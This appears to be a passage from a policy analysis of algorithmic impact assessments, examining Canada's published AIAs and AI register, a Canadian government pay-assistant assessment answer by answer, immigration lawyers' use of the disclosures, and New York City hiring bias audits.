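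These biases make the reported successes less convincing but should make most of the reported difficulties more convincing. If volunteers with outside facilitators couldn't tell when an answer was good enough, reluctant organisations without help would probably do worse. The complaints about suppliers are a partial exception, because a company has a reason to blame someone else for gaps in its own assessment. But teams at the streaming platform had similar trouble with systems their own colleagues had built.

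## What public records of completed assessments show

The public bodies in the Dutch pilots volunteered, and outsiders couldn't read most of what they wrote. Canada's federal departments have to complete the AIA and publish their answers, so the public records include departments that might never have volunteered.

The records are relevant to two arguments about institutions. Selbst thinks a good assessment depends on the good faith and knowledge of the organisation that writes it. Data & Society places more emphasis on the process around the document. Its report describes ten components of that process, including harms and redress, and explains how each can fail. On this view, even a candid assessment achieves little unless an accountability forum can question the organisation and require changes.

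Environmental law gives the second argument some support. US agencies presumably knew their own projects well, but they often wrote an adequate impact statement only after a lawsuit forced them to. Opponents probably sued over the weakest statements, so the lawsuits don't show how good the average one was.

### How many assessments Canada has published

In the directive's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one AIA, which came from the Treasury Board, the body that had created the requirement. The Board replied that departments were responsible for publishing their own results and that more would follow.

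*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that 22 completed assessments were public by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. Nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department. Others came from the employment, transport and veterans' departments and the federal police.

At least four more AIAs have appeared since then, bringing the total to at least 26 in about seven years. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, where departments post their results, has one from November 2024 for a border agency programme that involves a smartphone app and facial recognition. The government released another in June 2025 on inspections of employers who hire temporary foreign workers, and a third in August 2025 on facial recognition for passports. The fourth, from March 2026, covers an AI assistant for staff who handle federal employees' pay.

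Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials responsible for the AIA, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over the first five years. IT departments often ran the early ones, and he suggested that technical staff with no background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to do them. He also thought that departments produced stronger assessments when they worked with his team, which is optional. Deshaies was judging his own programme, but his account fits Selbst's argument, since the quality of the results depended on who filled in the same questionnaire.

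### Why the count doesn't give a compliance rate

The Canadian government published its first public register of AI systems on 28 November 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The register lists 409 systems at 42 organisations. For several reasons, dividing 26 by 409 (about 6%) does not give the share of their AI systems that departments assess.

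The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive applies only to systems in production, not to those in test environments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 44% were in development and 39%, or about 160, were in production. Many of those 160 translate documents, summarise recordings or search legal databases. They don't help to make administrative decisions, so their departments don't need an AIA for them.

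Some of the 26 assessments also cover systems that are not among the 409. An AIA can cover a simple rule-based program, which a department might not consider AI.

If 50 of the 160 systems in production supported administrative decisions and 20 of the published AIAs covered them, the compliance rate would be 40%. If 100 of the systems supported such decisions, the same 20 AIAs would give a rate of 20%. The register's totals don't show how many systems support administrative decisions, so someone would have to go through the entries one at a time to estimate that number.

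The OECD describes the register as an early version, which the government compiled from existing sources such as AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. Systems with a published AIA were therefore easier to find than those without. If this distorts the picture, it probably makes departments look more compliant than they are.

Das and colleagues also cite a list, kept at Western University in Ontario, of 303 automated government tools. Only 4% of them, about 12, had a public government assessment. The same objection applies, because the directive may not have covered all 303.

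A better test is to pick a system that clearly affects people and look for its records. Das and colleagues did this with Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used in processing applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it for years. The register has no entry under that name, so an applicant who searched for Chinook would find nothing, though the department may have entered it under another name.

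### What the register leaves out

Das and colleagues also examined what the entries contain. Each has fields including the system's purpose, users, status, data sources, developer and expected results. The researchers coded the descriptions using a framework that covers the software, the procedures around it and the judgment of the staff who use it.

| Feature | Share of the 409 systems |
| --- | --- |
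| Intended for government employees | 86.3% |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% |
| Data not specified | 24.4% |
| Developed inside the government | 43.3% |
| Developed by an outside vendor | 38.1% |

The first figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts the people who operate a system, not the people it affects. The council's users are its recruiters, and applicants never touch the software. Similarly, officers at the border agency use SSAName3 to flag travellers and goods that may be high-risk. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a match, so a traveller couldn't tell whether a flag leads to a second look or an automatic search.

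Entries also rarely mention how employees learn to interpret a system's output or notice its mistakes. Some describe a system as a pilot, which warns the reader that its performance is uncertain. Others present identity checks as reliable or don't mention errors at all. An entry for software that checks identity documents refers to what happens "when certain criteria are met", but doesn't explain how often a blurred photograph or an unusual document causes a failure.

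When an entry gives a figure, it may be about speed. The entry for ProteBee, a document analysis tool, has a target of cutting processing time by at least half. The target is checkable, but a tool could meet it and still make more mistakes than the staff did.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see a system exists but can't use the entry to challenge it. This is a fair description of many entries, but it is less clear what the omissions reveal about the departments. The government assembled this first version from documents that officials had written for other purposes, so a blank about training doesn't show that nobody was trained. The coding also involved a lot of interpretation. One researcher did the first round, the team settled disagreements by discussion, and they didn't measure how consistently they applied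 the codes.

The AIA questionnaire asks about errors, appeals and effects on people, so a completed AIA should fill some of these gaps, depending on the answers.

### One assessment, answer by answer

Faults in Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll system, have left many federal employees with unresolved pay problems. In March 2026 Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the payroll, published an AIA for its Compensation Virtual Assistant. The department's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) describes the assistant as a search tool that checks pay advisers' questions against approved policies and writes a summary with links to the original documents.

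An adviser can easily check whether the links work and support the summary. The department also wrote that the tool "improves the pay experience for public servants". To check this claim, an outsider would need to know how long people waited and how often they received the wrong amount, before and after the tool was introduced.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, published in August 2024, gives the full answers for a similar project, a prototype assistant for the same staff. The prototype reads the details of a case, compares them with collective agreements and instructions, and advises staff on how to resolve it. It began with "acting" cases more than a year old, in which someone temporarily fills a higher-paid job.

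#### What an outsider could check

The score is the easiest part to verify. Adding up the answers gives 54 risk points and 38 mitigation points, which match the department's totals. The tool then took off 15% for the mitigations, leaving 45.9, which it rounded to 46. This put the project at Level II, or moderate impact.

Questions about data accounted for 31 of the 54 points. The four questions about effects on people's rights, equality, health and finances accounted for only five. The department got eight points just for taking input from a connected device and linking the assistant to other IT systems.

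Other statements vary widely in how far anyone could test them.

| What the department stated | What an outsider would need in order to check it |
| --- | --- |
| The project has 54 risk points | The published answers |
| It will publish its process for testing data for bias | The document, though the answer sets no date for it |
| The assistant has cut the time staff spend on acting cases by an average of 22% | The number of cases, the dates, and times with and without the assistant |
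| Staff can see the steps behind each recommendation and correct it | Access to the assistant, or a sample of its logs |
| The system will be "very effective" | A definition of "effective" |
| It will have "no impacts" on equality, dignity, privacy or autonomy | Figures on mistakes and delays for different groups of employees |

The 22% reduction in time per case is the most specific performance claim in the assessment. A case that used to take an hour would now take about 47 minutes. That matters to people who have waited over a year, but the assessment has no equivalent figure for mistakes. Suppose staff use the assistant on 1,000 cases, it gives bad advice in 50, and they notice the problem in 40. Ten people would still get the wrong pay, and the measured time saving would be the same.

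The department relies heavily on staff to catch such errors, and wrote that staff would make every decision themselves. The directive then in force allowed a Level II system to decide without a person, so the department chose this safeguard voluntarily. If the department later let the assistant close cases by itself, it would have to update the AIA, and a reader could compare the two versions.

A small comparison of that kind is already possible because Public Services and Procurement Canada published an earlier version of the same assessment. Both versions have 54 risk points, but the earlier one has 37 mitigation points instead of 38.

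#### Answers that don't fit together

Some weaknesses are visible without any outside evidence. The department rated the effect on people's health and well-being as moderate, which added two risk points. But it explained the rating by citing a benefit, that pay staff would have less repetitive work and feel more satisfied. It didn't discuss the health of employees whose pay is wrong, who seem to be the people most at risk.

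The department rated the effect on people's economic interests as little or none, even though the assistant gives advice about their pay. In its explanation, it mentioned cost savings and faster resolution of cases. Elsewhere in the assessment, it described its clients as particularly vulnerable. Someone might miss the rent before staff correct a wrong payment, although the department rated the effects as likely reversible because staff can make such corrections. Changing the answer from "little to no impact" to "moderate" would have added only one point to the score of 54.

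Two other answers seem to contradict each other. In the risk section, the department reported that the assistant would take data from a connected device and link to other IT systems. In the mitigation section, it claimed a point for using information in a closed system, with no connection to the internet or any other system. Perhaps one answer described a test environment and the other the finished product, but a peer reviewer should have asked about the discrepancy.

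The department stated that it neither had nor planned a recourse process for people who wanted to challenge a decision. It also said it hadn't yet checked whether its use of personal information was consistent with its existing privacy assessments. The lack of a recourse process is serious because the directive requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision. Federal employees may have other ways to dispute their pay, but the department didn't mention any in its answer. The project still qualified for the 15% deduction.

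These admissions count somewhat against the most pessimistic reading of Selbst, because a fixed question can get an organisation to disclose something awkward that it might have left out of a report it designed itself. But the department lost at most some mitigation points for lacking a recourse process, and publishing the answer didn't oblige anyone to respond. Data & Society's argument seems stronger here, because a union could find the answer and complain, but it would need a forum with the power to make the department create an appeal route.

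The prototype was still at the design stage, when some vagueness is reasonable. This assessment may also be unusually good or bad, so it can't show what the others are like.

### Why scores are hard to compare

A reader who wants to know whether a score is high might look at other published AIAs. The results are confusing.

| System | Raw score | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay assistant prototype | 54 | II |
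| AI evaluation of job candidates | 33 | I |
| Choosing which employment insurance cases officers should review | 30 | I |
| Reducing a backlog of employment insurance cases | 27 | II |

The last system has the lowest score but a higher level than the two above it. The Government of Canada's *Résultats de l'évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique*, the French version of that assessment, shows a final score of 27 as well, so a deduction doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the department used a version of the questionnaire with fewer available points. Under the current maximum of 169, a score of 27 is 16%, which is Level I. It would reach Level II, at the usual threshold of 25%, only if the maximum were below about 108.

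The Government of Canada's other employment insurance assessment describes random manual spot checks as an extra safeguard. This commitment is useful because an outsider could ask how many cases staff checked and how many mistakes they found. The raw score and the level don't reflect whether the checks found anything.

The second row of the table is the closest real counterpart to the council's software. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat assessed its own plan to use AI to evaluate job candidates. The project scored 33 points, which put it at Level I, defined in the questionnaire as "little to no impact". The invented example, in which a federal department used the council's software, scored 90, so it may have exaggerated how high hiring projects score.

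Being turned down for a job has a significant effect on a candidate. The low level could still be defensible if people review the evaluations carefully and the system uses little data. But under the 2023 directive, a Level I project needed neither peer review nor an analysis of effects by gender, age or disability, the two requirements most likely to reveal a gap like the council's 12 points. The Secretariat also designed the questionnaire, so it was rating its own project on its own scale, and the directive did not require an outside expert to review the result.

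### How immigration lawyers have used the records

The best evidence that published AIAs are useful comes from immigration law. The immigration department's automated tools help sort applications, and their output can influence whether someone may work in Canada or a couple has to live apart. Kaye reports that the department's AIAs are the main public source of information about these tools for Will Tao, the lawyer who was surprised to see one AIA published with an analysis of effects by gender and age.

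Tao and other lawyers had asked for such analyses before with little success, and Tao called this one "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". The analysis helped them learn that medical requests, as well as travel history and country of origin, affected how a tool for an international youth work programme categorised applicants.

This matters because a lawyer can't challenge the use of a factor without knowing about it. If the tool sends applicants with little travel history for closer review, a lawyer who knows this can explain in the application why a 19-year-old has never been abroad, and can ask whether the rule disadvantages people from poorer countries. Kaye's evidence is about access to information, and Kaye doesn't report that anyone won a case or that the department changed a tool as a result.

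Tao's praise for this disclosure is more convincing because he has also criticised the AIA process. He found the analysis attached to the form most revealing. Departments may be publishing such documents more often. The portal's keywords for the 2025 passport assessment include gender-based analysis and peer review, which suggests that the department released more than the questionnaire.

Lawyers like Tao are an informal accountability forum. They have the expertise and a strong reason to read assessments closely, and they can take individual cases to court. But they follow immigration because their clients depend on immigration decisions. Assessments of tools that sort benefit claims or evaluate job candidates may have no comparable readers, and the people turned down may never learn that an assessment exists.

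Journalists can also fill this role. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot run by the city of San José, California. A newspaper put the pilot on its front page while the assessment was under way. Young and Kneese treat the deployer's response to the evidence as the most important question about such assessments. It is also the question readers are least likely to be able to answer from a published form, because the organisation usually completes the form before it responds.

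### Hiring audits in New York

Canada is unusual in publishing the answers. The public can use a US federal agency's yearly list of AI uses to count its high-impact systems, but the list doesn't include the agency's reasoning, as the published answers for the pay assistant do.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an independent auditor carries out yearly bias audits, and the employer must publish a summary. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), for example, covers the Soft Skills Platform, a tool made by the company Harver to assess job candidates. It has sections on unequal results between groups, governance and risk assessment, and it sets out the responsibilities of the auditor and of Harver.

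Such an audit is in some ways more useful to an outsider than an AIA. Someone other than the software's owner did the checking, and the audit mainly reports measured differences between groups, where an AIA might contain only a yes or no. But an audit of a supplier's platform may not match what happens at a particular employer. Suppose two employers use the same test, each with 1,000 candidates, half of them women and half men. One passes 90% of both groups, while the other sets a higher cut-off and passes 60% of women and 75% of men. The pooled pass rates are 75% for women and 82.5% for men, a ratio of about 91%, which is well above four-fifths. At the second employer alone, the ratio is 80%, exactly four-fifths.

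The larger problem is that employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software. If the council were a New York employer, it might publish no audit, arguing that its recruiters make the hiring decisions. A researcher who found no audit on its website couldn't tell whether the council had broken the law, had decided it didn't apply, or didn't use such software.

Counting published audits has the same weakness as dividing Canada's AIAs by the number of systems in its register, because outsiders don't know how many audits or AIAs there should be. The city could reduce this uncertainty by requiring employers that use scoring software but consider themselves exempt to publish their reasons. Regulators would then have a list of doubtful cases to investigate.
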